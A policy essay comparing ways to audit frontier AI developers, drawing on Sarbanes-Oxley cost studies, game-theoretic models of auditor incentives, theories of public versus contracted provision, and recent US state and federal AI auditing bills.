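Companies with less than $75 million of publicly held shares could delay complying with Section 404, so *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above and just below that cutoff. Because the two groups should otherwise be very similar, a sudden difference at the cutoff is probably due to the rule. The rule raised audit fees by 86% in 2004, or about $528,000 for the average company in the comparison, according to *SOX after Ten Years*, a 2014 review of the research. The extra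 fees that year were about 0.4% of the average company's value, which was about $135 million. Iliev found that companies also reported their earnings more cautiously, but that on balance complying lowered the market value of small firms.

The 2004 figure includes start-up costs. By 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion were paying an average of $350,000 for the auditor's report on controls, according to *SOX after Ten Years*. But Jenny McCallen and three colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, found that the fall in costs near the cutoff didn't last. Between 2004 and 2015, companies that had to comply paid 50% more in audit fees than exempt ones and had 25% higher overheads. The gap shrank in 2009 and 2010, then widened again when regulators began to examine auditors' work more closely. The researchers found no evidence that the extra auditing made financial statements more reliable.

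Some companies kept the value of their publicly held shares low to avoid the rule. *Estimating the Compliance Costs of Securities Regulation* found an unusual number of companies just below the $75 million cutoff after the law passed, but no such bunching before. Companies near the cutoff reduced the value of their publicly held shares by about $1.7 million, which implies that they expected compliance to cost them $4 million to $6 million over time, after subtracting any benefit to themselves.

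These studies are good evidence that small companies paid more for the audits than they got back. They don't prove that society lost, because a company's market value leaves out benefits to everyone else. In a 2013 government survey that *SOX after Ten Years* describes, 30% of companies said the auditor's report had raised investors' confidence in their own company, while 52% said such reports had made them more confident in other companies' accounts. One would expect this pattern if much of the benefit went to outsiders.

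Auditors also missed many problems. The US Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) describes a study of companies that had to correct their accounts. Auditors had earlier given 66% of them a good report on their controls and the rest a bad one.

### Competing labels and overlapping rules

Environmental labels show how an extra certificate can make things worse. In *Competing Environmental Labels* (2014), the economists Carolyn Fischer and Thomas Lyon modeled a strict label from an environmental group and a rival label from industry. They found that having both labels may be worse for the environment than having only the strict one, even if both are accurate.

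Suppose a strict label cuts a company's pollution by 10 units and a weak one cuts it by 4. If only the strict label exists and five companies adopt it, pollution falls by 50 units. If three of them switch to the weak label once it appears, and three unlabeled companies also adopt it, the total reduction shrinks to 44 units, even though eight companies now have a label. AI developers could similarly choose an easy audit over a demanding one if customers couldn't tell the two apart.

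Overlapping laws could add to the number of AI audits. Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models, according to the law firm Cooley (2026). California's governor signed two AI auditing laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets criteria for independent verification organizations, and AB 1405 bars unregistered people from doing certain AI audits from 2029, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Virginia is studying a similar system, and a draft federal bill would license verification organizations nationally, according to DLA Piper (2026). Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists two more California bills that would require separate child-safety audits of companion chatbots. Each had passed one chamber by the end of May.

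The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed SB 813. In a letter that August, BSA (2026) argued that California was creating its own class of approved auditors before deciding which uses of AI needed an audit, and that the state's criteria could drift away from international standards. The association also objected to a provision that makes an audit relevant in a lawsuit over harm from AI. The bill leaves audits voluntary, but BSA expected companies to buy them to protect themselves in such lawsuits. The pressure is the same as in the certificate example, but it comes from courts instead of buyers. If judges and juries take the lack of an audit as a sign of carelessness, even a careful company has to get one.

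BSA's members include companies that might have to pay for these audits, and in its letter BSA makes predictions without measuring any costs. One member, OpenAI, supported both California laws. BSA would rather have companies assess their own risks, which would be cheaper but would give outsiders less reason to trust the results.

The cost of duplicate audits depends on whether states accept each other's results. Suppose it costs $500,000 to test a developer's safeguards and $50,000 to write up the results for one state. If five states accept the same tests, the developer pays $750,000. If each state requires its own, the developer pays $2.75 million. Repeating a test can still catch faults that the first one missed. If each of two independent tests has an 80% chance of finding a fault, the chance that at least one finds it is 96%. A third test adds only about 3 percentage points, and if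 all the auditors use the same checklist, even the second may add almost nothing.

### The burden on small developers

An audit has fixed costs, so it takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* reported government figures showing that public companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, compared with 13 cents for companies worth over $1 billion. Section 404 of Sarbanes-Oxley can't have caused the whole gap, because regulators had just given small companies more time to comply with it, so ordinary audits are also relatively expensive for small firms.

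More recently, GAO found that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption from having an auditor report on its controls. The sample of 98 companies may not be representative. A cost of that size could matter a great deal to an AI startup with ten employees but hardly at all to a company that spends billions training models.

The burden is therefore a reason to exempt small, low-risk developers, and work on licensed AI auditors also finds that auditing can over-regulate when risks are low. But the burden is a weak argument against the Illinois rule, which applies to large frontier developers. Small vendors are more likely to face the cost when corporate customers demand certificates. Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman and so has an interest in selling audits, accepts that high prices could shut small firms out. In *Schellman CEO*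 (2026), she argues that requirements should match the risks.

### Checklists and deeper tests

A narrow audit can do harm if people mistake it for a broad one. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a limited scope and writes a favorable report, which customers then take as an endorsement of the whole system. Those customers may stop asking about the risks the evaluator never examined.

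Checklists can also use up time that a company would have spent on something better. If a developer gives outside assessors 30 days of its engineers' time, a checklist that takes 25 days leaves only five for trying to break the model's safeguards. *SOX after Ten Years* summarizes interviews in which corporate directors raised a similar concern about Sarbanes-Oxley, that a focus on compliance came at the expense of managing risk. Their testimony is about accounting and doesn't establish how often the same thing happens in AI.

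The evidence is stronger that required audits can displace other audits. Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone* describes a study of what happened when public companies suddenly needed more work from a limited supply of auditors. Private companies cut their use of independently checked accounts in bank financing by 12%, and fee increases for nonprofits more than doubled. Over the longer run, the number of firms auditing nonprofits rose by 26%.

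AI auditing could come under similar strain, since Faveri and colleagues found that demand for qualified AI auditors far exceeded supply in 2024. If the few people who can test for catastrophic risks have to fill in compliance forms under a new rule, there will be more audits but less useful testing. The danger is smaller when different people do the testing and the compliance work. Desai describes a joint offering that combines SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification that includes quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Such a package can save a vendor from paying twice for the same evidence, and it leaves the testing to people who know how to do it.

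## The case for a licensed private market

Supporters of a licensed private market accept much of both earlier arguments. They agree that developers left to themselves may buy too few serious tests and too many easy certificates. They propose that the government decide what result it wants, license private bodies to check for it, and let those bodies compete for developers' business.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a regulatory market. Suppose a government wants no AI model to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. It sets that outcome as a target but doesn't prescribe how to reach it. Private overseers apply for licenses by showing that their methods can achieve the outcome. Each developer must then hire a licensed overseer, which sets detailed requirements, tests the developer's models and charges a fee.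 To renew its license, an overseer must show that its clients met the government's targets, according to *Both eyes open* (Bova 2024).

Under this arrangement, the government doesn't have to know the best way to test a model. If one overseer can do for $200,000 what its rivals do for $500,000, it can undercut them and still make a profit. But if its cheaper method lets dangerous models through, it should lose its license. A government agency that does all the testing itself can't lose the work to a competitor.

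### Compulsion and what developers receive

Hadfield and Clark's plan requires developers to take part, so it need only offer them permission to operate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make participation voluntary. A developer that opts in must meet a "heightened standard of care," and a government-authorized private body checks that it does. In return, the developer gets protection from tort liability (lawsuits over harm) when customers misuse its models. For example, if a criminal used a certified model to commit fraud, the developer would be protected from a lawsuit by the victims.

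Ball wants several private bodies to compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. A developer that disliked all of them could remain under ordinary law. Ball limits the protection to tort law because he is mainly concerned with physical harm and property loss. If the private bodies also checked for algorithmic bias, he would extend the protection to civil rights law.

Developers will join a voluntary scheme only if the legal protection is worth more to them than the cost of meeting the standard. Those with the most to fix may therefore stay out, because they would have to spend the most to comply. A compulsory scheme covers them too, but if the government chooses a bad standard, every developer has to meet it.

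Ball wants the private bodies to oversee whole companies, including their security, research practices and unreleased models. He argues that rules about individual models go out of date quickly because developers change their models almost weekly. Kalkar and colleagues think a finding should instead apply to one version of a system in one kind of use, and that assessors should look again when either changes. If certification brings legal protection, a certificate for the whole company could extend that protection to a model that nobody tested, while a certificate for one version might expire within a week.

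Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification organizations (IVOs), has supported both voluntary and compulsory schemes. It was the source of California's SB 813, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *California AI Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), and early drafts of that bill offered legal protection to developers that volunteered. Fathom also welcomed the federal FRONTIER Act, which would have made assessment compulsory for the largest developers, and praised it for combining one public standard, competing verifiers and licenses that the government can revoke. Ball was a fellow at Fathom when he wrote his paper, so his support for competing private bodies is not independent of Fathom's.

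### Paying auditors when government can't judge them

A government that licenses auditors may not be able to tell the good ones from the bad. Bova, working with Alessandro Di Stefano and The Anh Han, used game theory to examine how the government should pay them. The model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor first chooses between high-quality and low-quality work. Good work requires better tools and staff, so before any government payment, a good auditor has a net loss of 1 and a bad one breaks even. In the main example, a good auditor has a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, and a bad one never catches any.

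The companies race in pairs to develop a new AI capability. Skipping safety work speeds a company up but risks a disaster that would make it lose the prize. An auditor that catches an unsafe company slows it to half the speed of a safe one. A company can choose to be always safe, always unsafe, or safe only when it sees that its auditor is good. Over time, auditors and companies copy peers that are doing better, and occasionally one tries something new.

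The simplest policy is to pay every auditor the same amount. If the payment is 1.2, a good auditor ends up with 0.2 and a bad one with 1.2. Raising the payment doesn't help, because the bad auditor always ends up with 1 more than the good one.

Paying auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch would reward only good auditors, since bad ones catch none, but it wouldn't sustain good auditing. With a bounty of 1.2, a good auditor whose companies are always unsafe expects 0.6 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.28, which is still worse than doing bad work. A bounty of 5 would raise that to 2, so auditors would invest in quality. Companies would then start behaving safely, leaving good auditors with nobody to catch. Those auditors would lose 1 each and go back to bad work, and companies would start cutting corners again. A bigger bounty can't prevent this, because auditors earn it only when they catch an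 unsafe company.

Bova recommends "vigilant incentives", in which the government pays every auditor 1.2 but takes the money back if the auditor fails to catch an unsafe company. The table compares this with the bounty at the same payment.

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: bad auditor | Vigilant: good auditor | Vigilant: bad auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
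| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

When companies are safe only under a good auditor, the good auditor keeps its payment because there is nothing to miss. The bad auditor loses its payment because its companies cut corners and it doesn't notice. Good work now pays better, by 0.2. In general, the payment g has to satisfy

g > (r_L − r_H)/(1 − p_L²)

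where r_L and r_H are the net profits of bad and good auditors before the payment, and p_L is a bad auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. If p_L is zero, g has to be more than 1. If bad auditors catch half of unsafe companies, they keep the payment more often, and g has to be more than 1.33.

In the model, vigilant incentives produce many good auditors in the cases where they are useful, but don't eliminate bad ones. When companies are always safe, a bad auditor collects 1.2 for doing nothing, so auditors become complacent and unsafe behavior returns. When companies are always unsafe, even a good auditor usually loses its payment.

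Bova also tried combining the two schemes. Paying 20% of the money as bounties destroyed the market for good auditing, but paying 10% did not. The payoffs suggest this is because taking 20% out of a payment of 1.2 leaves 0.96, which is less than the extra cost of good work, while taking out 10% leaves 1.08, which is more. A larger budget should fix this, so the result is a weak argument against ever paying a bounty.

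Many technology companies pay "bug bounties" to outside researchers who report security flaws. These programs work reasonably well because the companies offer the rewards themselves and nobody punishes the companies for the flaws. Bova warns that they could fail as audits if a regulator began penalizing companies for what the researchers found. A rating system that ranked auditors by how many violations they caught could fail in the same way.

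### When auditors slow companies too much

Over-regulation in the model means slowing companies that society would prefer to let take risks. Let s be how many times faster a company works if it skips safety. When the prize for winning the race is large, the model's payoffs imply that companies will be unsafe when society would prefer them to be safe if the risk of disaster is between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

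The paper's corresponding inequalities are reversed, but its charts and examples fit these limits. If skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast, the range is 33% to 78%. Above 78%, companies choose safety without an auditor. Below 33%, any slowing of unsafe companies counts as over-regulation in the model.

These are very high risks to call acceptable. If skipping safety made a company four times as fast, acting against a company with a 70% risk of disaster would count as over-regulation in the model. This is because the basic version measures social welfare by adding up the companies' payoffs. In that version, a company that causes a disaster loses its prize, but no one else is harmed.

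Bova concludes that auditing would mostly over-regulate language models, using an illustration in which they carry a risk of about 50% and skipping safety makes development four times as fast. That may be right for errors that mainly drive away the developer's customers, but not for a model that could help someone build a weapon. When Bova adds harm to outsiders worth about 20% of society's benefit from getting the technology early, auditing does much better, and if the harm is large enough, over-regulation is no longer an important concern.

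The same issue affects his comparison with direct government regulation. He assumes that a government regulator would also catch 60% of unsafe companies. The regulator would stop all the unsafe behavior in the range where society wants safety, while private auditors would miss some because some of them do bad work. But the regulator would also keep catching companies when risks were low. Private auditors would mostly give up then, because they couldn't change the companies' behavior and would lose their payments. Bova therefore favors private auditors when the government doesn't know how large the risks are.

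The comparison leaves out harm to outsiders. If that harm is large, the regulator's persistence becomes an advantage over private auditors, who tend to give up. The model's case for private auditing is therefore strongest where developers bear most of the harm themselves, which is also where they have the most reason to buy audits without a government scheme.

### What government has to discover

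Vigilant incentives depend on the government finding out which auditors missed something. In the model it always does. Suppose instead that it discovers a missed failure with probability d. If companies are safe only under a good auditor, the good auditor earns g − 1 and the bad one earns g(1 − d) on average. Good work pays better only if

g > 1/d

If the government discovers half of the failures that auditors miss, the payment has to be more than twice the extra cost of good work. If it discovers one in ten, the payment has to be more than ten times that cost, and every auditor has to receive it.

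A fine would be cheaper. With a payment of 1.2 and a 10% chance of discovery, a fine of more than 8.8 would make bad work pay less than good work. Bova finds that a large enough penalty can eliminate bad auditing except where risks are very low. But good auditors also miss things, and they might leave the market if an honest mistake could ruin them. An auditor with few assets might be unable to pay the fine.

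Discovery is hardest for rare catastrophes. If a failure causes a disaster only once in thirty years, a bad auditor can collect its payments for decades before anyone notices. The government could look for near misses or repeat some audits itself. Repeating one audit in ten with a perfectly reliable test would give d = 10%. But to repeat even a few audits well, the government would need much of the expertise that a licensed market was supposed to make unnecessary. Bova accepts that private auditing needs a government that understands the latest systems and can monitor companies independently.

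Some of the model's other assumptions fit the most advanced AI poorly. In the model, companies can judge an auditor's quality even though the government can't. Vigilant incentives also work less well with 10 companies than with 50, and only a few companies build the most capable models. Bova also leaves out collusion. Because the model assigns auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own, it can't show whether competition for clients improves auditing.

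### The law so far

California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO, according to the final text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). By January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs and develop procedures for suspending them. An organization seeking designation may charge market rates to the companies it assesses, but its fee can't depend on the result. Once designated, it must report each year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding.

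The final version of SB 813 dropped the legal protection in its early drafts, which are included in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The first draft to deal with AI made certification an affirmative defense, so a developer could use it to defeat a claim over an injury that a certified model had caused. The next draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the injured person could try to disprove. The final law makes an audit that follows a standard identified under it "relevant to, but not conclusive of," such a case. This gives a developer some evidence to use in court, but much less protection than Ball would offer.

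Another draft would have had a state commission write standards for AI audits, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law has no commission. It directs the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. It also directs the agency to accept audits done for similar requirements where practicable, which partly addresses BSA's concern about duplication.

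AB 1405's registration rule, which starts in 2029, covers audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Under the independence rules in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't review their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during its audit. They also can't assign anyone who, within the past year, had material responsibility at the client for the subject of the audit. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client for a year after the audit, but the final law lets them join as soon as the audit ends.

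Registration under AB 1405 is much easier to get than the kind of license Hadfield and Clark want. An auditor has to describe its methods and the basis for any claims about their accuracy, but it doesn't have to prove that the methods work. The state can remove auditors from the register if they break the rules. An auditor must give the client a report that includes the audit's limitations, but no one has to publish it. The law may therefore improve the quality of audits without giving the public much more information.

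Connecticut passed a law in May 2026 that created a pilot program. The state can select up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against its own risk standards, according to Kalkar and colleagues. This is closer to a regulatory market than California's system because the government chooses both the standards and the assessors.

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress in July 2026. The bill defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Licensed IVOs would have assessed the largest developers of such models, those with more than $5 billion in revenue according to PolicyRisk. Kalkar and colleagues report that the assessments would have taken place every six months. The IVOs would have checked whether a developer's safety plans adequately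 reduced catastrophic risk, which the bill defined as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The Commerce Department would have issued the licenses and could have suspended models that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

As introduced, the bill would also have blocked new state laws on auditing the most advanced AI developers, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. States would have kept their authority to protect consumers and minors, as BillTrack50 notes. The House referred the bill to committee on July 23, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

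### Whether competition raises standards

Suppose a strict audit costs a developer $4 million: a $1 million fee and $3 million in repairs and delay. A lax audit costs $500,000 in total. If both earn the same certificate, most developers will choose the lax one, and strict auditors will have to relax their standards or close. Bova also expects companies to pay more to auditors who are likely to judge them favorably, and a license alone doesn't remove that temptation.

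Now suppose that a developer loses $10 million if its auditor loses its license, because the developer has to stop selling its models until another auditor has checked them. A lax audit saves $3.5 million, so it is worth the risk only if the chance that the auditor loses its license is below 35%. If the chance is higher, developers prefer strict auditors, who then compete to find the same faults at lower cost. This competition can also encourage better methods, but without enforcement, lax audits would still cost developers less.

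Competition can also weaken enforcement, because an auditor fears losing its license only if the license is valuable. Suppose bad work saves an auditor $1 million but carries a 20% chance of losing the license. If the auditor expects $10 million in future profits, the risk costs it $2 million on average, which is more than it saves. If competition has cut its expected profits to $3 million, the risk costs only $600,000, and the auditor profits from doing bad work.

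A government could protect those profits by limiting the number of licenses, as Connecticut's pilot does, or by setting a minimum fee. Either would reduce the price competition that makes a licensed market attractive. If there were few auditors, the government would also find it harder to shut one down, because that auditor's clients might not find another. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have directed the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, to monitor whether there were enough verifiers.

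Licensing also has to be based on how well an auditor's clients perform, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. SB 813 directs California's agency to consider suspending designated organizations for false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, failure to follow standards and conduct that casts doubt on their competence. The list doesn't specifically include harm later caused by systems they approved. If the agency ignores such harm, these organizations will be in much the same position as auditors who receive Bova's flat payment. They will earn the same fee whether or not they catch anything, even though careful work costs them more.

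The agency could avoid this by investigating serious incidents and treating an obvious miss as evidence of incompetence. It could also give every designated organization the same test system, with known faults, and compare what they found. That would reveal bad auditors before anyone was hurt, even if real disasters were very rare. But an auditor that recognized the test might work harder on it than on a paying client's system, so the agency would have to disguise the test as an ordinary job.

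## The case for oversight by government itself

An agency that can catch bad auditors with disguised tests already has much of the expertise it would need to test AI models itself. Supporters of government provision think the agency should do this testing, at least for the most dangerous risks. A public tester doesn't depend on a developer's goodwill for its next job, and its staff don't make more money by doing less than they promised. However, they also have little financial incentive to do more.

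### What a contract leaves out

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, asked when a government should employ people to provide a service and when it should hire a contractor. The choice matters only when some of the quality is non-contractible, meaning the government can recognize it but can't describe it in terms a court would enforce. For example, a contract can require an AI evaluator to ask a model 500 questions about viruses, but it can't require the evaluator to notice that a strange answer deserves another week of work.

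In the model, whoever runs the service can put effort e into cutting costs and effort i into improving quality. Cost cuts save c(e) but reduce quality by b(e), without breaking the contract. Improvements are worth β(i), after subtracting what they cost to put in place. Society wants the provider to maximize

c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i

A contractor controls the operation, so it can cut costs without asking. It keeps the savings and ignores the damage to quality. To get paid for an improvement it has to bargain with the government, and Hart and colleagues assume that the two sides split the gain equally. The contractor therefore maximizes

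c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i

A public employee needs permission for both kinds of change, so the damage to quality comes into the bargaining. But the government can replace the employee and still use some of the employee's ideas. If λ is the share of the gains that depends on keeping the employee, the employee maximizes

(λ/2)[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i

The contractor cuts costs too much and improves quality too little. The public employee does too little of both, and improves quality less than the contractor unless λ is 1.

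Suppose c(e) = 4√e, β(i) = 4√i and λ = ½. The table shows the net value to society when cost cuts do different amounts of damage.

| Damage to quality, as a share of the savings | Best possible | Contractor | Public employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.3 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| 75% | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

The contractor is better if the damage is less than about 63% of the savings. If λ were 1, meaning that public employees had as much reason to improve quality as contractors do, the contractor would be better only if the damage were less than 33% of the savings.

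In general, contracting out is better when the contractor's shortcuts do little harm, or when there are few shortcuts to take and public employees have weak incentives. Public provision is better when shortcuts destroy nearly as much value as they save, and either improvements don't matter much or public employees have almost as much reason as contractors to make them. Contractors are always cheaper in the model, but the quality of their work can be higher or lower.

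Hart and colleagues assume that the harm from a cost cut never exceeds the savings. But if an evaluator saved $50,000 by skipping a test, and so missed a model's ability to help make a weapon, the harm could easily exceed the savings. That would strengthen the case for public provision.

Competition improves contractors' work most when the people using a service can judge its quality. Hart and colleagues expect it to work well for schools but less well for hospitals, because patients often can't tell when a hospital has saved money on their care. AI evaluation is more like hospital care, since customers can rarely tell a thorough test from a quick one.

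### Weapons tests, governance audits and benchmarks

A test of whether a model knows how to make a weapon is the best candidate for public provision. Hart and colleagues argue that contractors are well suited to making actual weapons, because a government can specify how the weapons must perform. It can require a missile to hit a target at a certain distance, for example. It can't set an equivalent requirement for a weapons-knowledge test, because an evaluator that reports no danger may have searched for months or barely looked.

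The government may also need to change its instructions suddenly, for instance when intelligence officers learn that a terrorist group is trying a new method. Hart and colleagues explain that governments don't contract out foreign policy because it is similarly unpredictable, and a contractor could charge a high price for every change of plan. They also explain that armies are public because a government can fire a general it suspects of treason, but might have to wait for a private army to breach its contract. A company that held the only record of which models could help build a nerve agent would have similar, though much weaker, power over the government.

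Neither the need for secrecy nor the example of weapons testing settles whether governments should oversee AI themselves. Governments already trust contractors with secret weapons designs, and weapons tests also need inventive people. If public employees have little reason to look for new dangers, a government could end up testing carefully only for old ones.

Governance audits are a closer call. An auditor might check whether a developer's safety team approved a release and whether managers overruled it. A contract can specify which records to read and whom to interview, but it can't ensure that the auditor asks good follow-up questions. Shortcuts would do some harm, but a public agency could find many of them by repeating part of the audit. A private auditor under public supervision therefore seems reasonable, especially since private auditors can bring experience from other industries.

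Routine benchmark tests are the work best suited to contractors, because the government can specify the questions, settings and scoring, then rerun a sample to check the results. Creating new benchmarks rewards invention, so contractors can help there too. In October 2026, the private company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It was Scale AI's first benchmark through a partnership with the American government's testing center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

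### How other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) reached similar conclusions by comparing nine existing audit systems, almost all American. The systems cover aircraft, radio devices, medical software, large online platforms, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and government contractors.

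For each system, they recorded how much of the work public bodies did in designing the audit, collecting the evidence and judging it. They then ranked the systems on features that might explain why this share varied. They estimated how uncertain the risks were from the length of technical standards and the share still being written, and how badly outsiders could be harmed from official risk registers. They also considered how intrusive the audit had to be, how sensitive the information was, and whether a few large firms dominated the industry.

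Public bodies did more where outsiders could suffer serious harm, the risks were uncertain, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. They also did more in industries with only a few large firms. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved at all three stages. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and public bodies judge only the auditors.

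Stein and colleagues propose a three-step procedure for deciding who should audit. A government decides how critical an audit is, identifies who has the staff, skills and access to do it efficiently, and assigns each stage to a suitable auditor. They want public bodies to take a direct part in safety-critical tests of AI models, especially when the evaluator sees some or all of a model's internal workings. They think private auditors may be more efficient at governance audits, security audits, and tests that use only a model's inputs and outputs.

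As a rough first approximation, they estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of public employees for AI audits, as it does for nuclear safety and life sciences. The number should rise with the industry's size, risk and concentration.

The comparison describes what governments do, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure how well the audits work. A public body might do most of the auditing in an industry because of an old accident or a powerful union. With only nine cases, it is also hard to separate the effects of having dangerous products and having few firms. The pattern is still useful because, across very different industries, governments have rarely left the most dangerous products to private auditors alone.

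Brundage and colleagues would give private organizations more of the work. They argue that using private auditors, both nonprofit and for-profit, would avoid relying entirely on governments for the necessary expertise, capacity and agility. They want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors," rather than developers, to police the auditors. This body would be modeled on the board that oversees American accounting firms. It could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say over its standards. Because it would be outside government, it could update its methods as quickly as a private organization.

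Several contributors to that paper work for organizations that could sell or perform these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and the testing company UL Solutions. But the two proposals are similar, and the Oxford researcher Robert Trager contributed to both. Each gives private auditors a large role and government final authority over standards. They differ mainly on whether civil servants should do the most sensitive tests themselves.

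Supervising a contractor can be difficult even when the contract is clear. Hart and colleagues describe an official investigation of ESMOR, a company that ran a detention center in New Jersey for the US immigration service until a riot in 1995. ESMOR had told its guards not to share information with the immigration officials who worked there. It also encouraged the service to reassign an officer who had complained about the center months before the riot. ESMOR sometimes broke its contract, and the service didn't do all it could to enforce it. An AI agency that never runs its own tests could easily become a similarly weak supervisor.

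### What the British and American institutes can do now

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British AI Security Institute's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

As a rough estimate, if each employee costs $250,000 a year, including overheads and computing, Britain's $80 million would pay for 320 people. That would cover the hundreds of staff that Stein and colleagues have in mind, but only if Britain's institute spent nothing on grants and contracts. The $10 million in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, would pay for only 40 people.

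Congress has considered spending more. A draft bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte would have authorized $100 million a year for the center, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a House committee advanced a separate bill by Obernolte in June 2026 to give the center a basis in law. Neither bill would have guaranteed a larger budget, because authorizing money only permits Congress to spend it.

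The center has better access to models than you would expect from its budget. It signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Outsiders see little of the resulting work. The center has stopped publishing reports on how safely some AI systems performed, and in August 2026 members of Congress began asking why. Britain's institute publishes Inspect, free software for running evaluations, and Stein and colleagues suggest that other institutes support private testers in the same way.

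### Government evaluators inside companies

The SAFE AI Act would give the American center a much larger job. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline in November 2026 and a discussion draft soon afterward. The outline includes safety plans, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). States could adopt stronger rules.

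Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies released them or used them internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Two rival bills, the revised FRONTIER Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would rely on independent verification organizations instead.

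Testing before internal use matters because a developer may use its most capable model for months before customers see it. An evaluator who works in the building could also ask an engineer to explain a strange result, which an evaluator who only reads reports could not easily do. But evaluators who work at a company for years may start to adopt its views, and they may be tempted by a well-paid job there. The government could move evaluators between companies every year or two and make them wait before taking a job with a developer.

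Hiring ten evaluators for each of six companies, at $250,000 each, would cost $15 million a year, more than the center's whole budget. The hiring might also have to wait, because most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the bill's biggest problem, given how fast AI is advancing.

### Charging developers for the review

A public tester can charge the companies it tests instead of relying only on taxes. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that decides whether they can sell a new drug. A company pays whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it can't take its application to a more lenient regulator. For AI, Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees.

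Suppose the government wants to spend $100 million a year on testing, and developers submit 40 models a year. A fee of $2.5 million per model would cover the cost. But if testing is voluntary, a fee gives developers a reason not to submit. User fees therefore make sense mainly where developers need government approval to release a model.

The agency's income could still affect its judgment. If two developers paid most of the fees, its managers might worry about having to cut staff whenever one of them threatened to release fewer models. An annual charge based on a developer's revenue would be safer than a charge per model, because the agency wouldn't lose money by being slow or strict.

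Fees can also give an industry influence over how an agency works. The FDA negotiates with drug companies before Congress renews the fees every five years, and it commits to deadlines for its reviews. Deadlines can prevent needless delay, but an agency that has promised a decision in ten months has less freedom to take longer if it needs to. The pressure to decide quickly would be greater for AI, because a developer may have a better model within ten months.

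### Pay, politics and power

A fixed pay scale could be the biggest practical obstacle to government testing. Suppose a public institute can offer a researcher $200,000 and an AI developer can offer $800,000. Some people will take the lower salary because they care about the work or want to examine models from several companies, but an institute that needs hundreds of specialists can't count on finding enough such people.

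Pay limits also matter in Hart and colleagues' model. Good AI researchers are hard to replace, which suggests that λ is close to 1 and that they could demand a large share of the value of their ideas. If the government isn't allowed to pay them that share, they have no more reason to innovate than people who are easy to replace. In the earlier example, public provision was better once damage reached 33% if λ was 1, but only once it reached 63% if λ was ½. Exempting a testing institute from ordinary pay rules could therefore improve its work as well as its recruitment.

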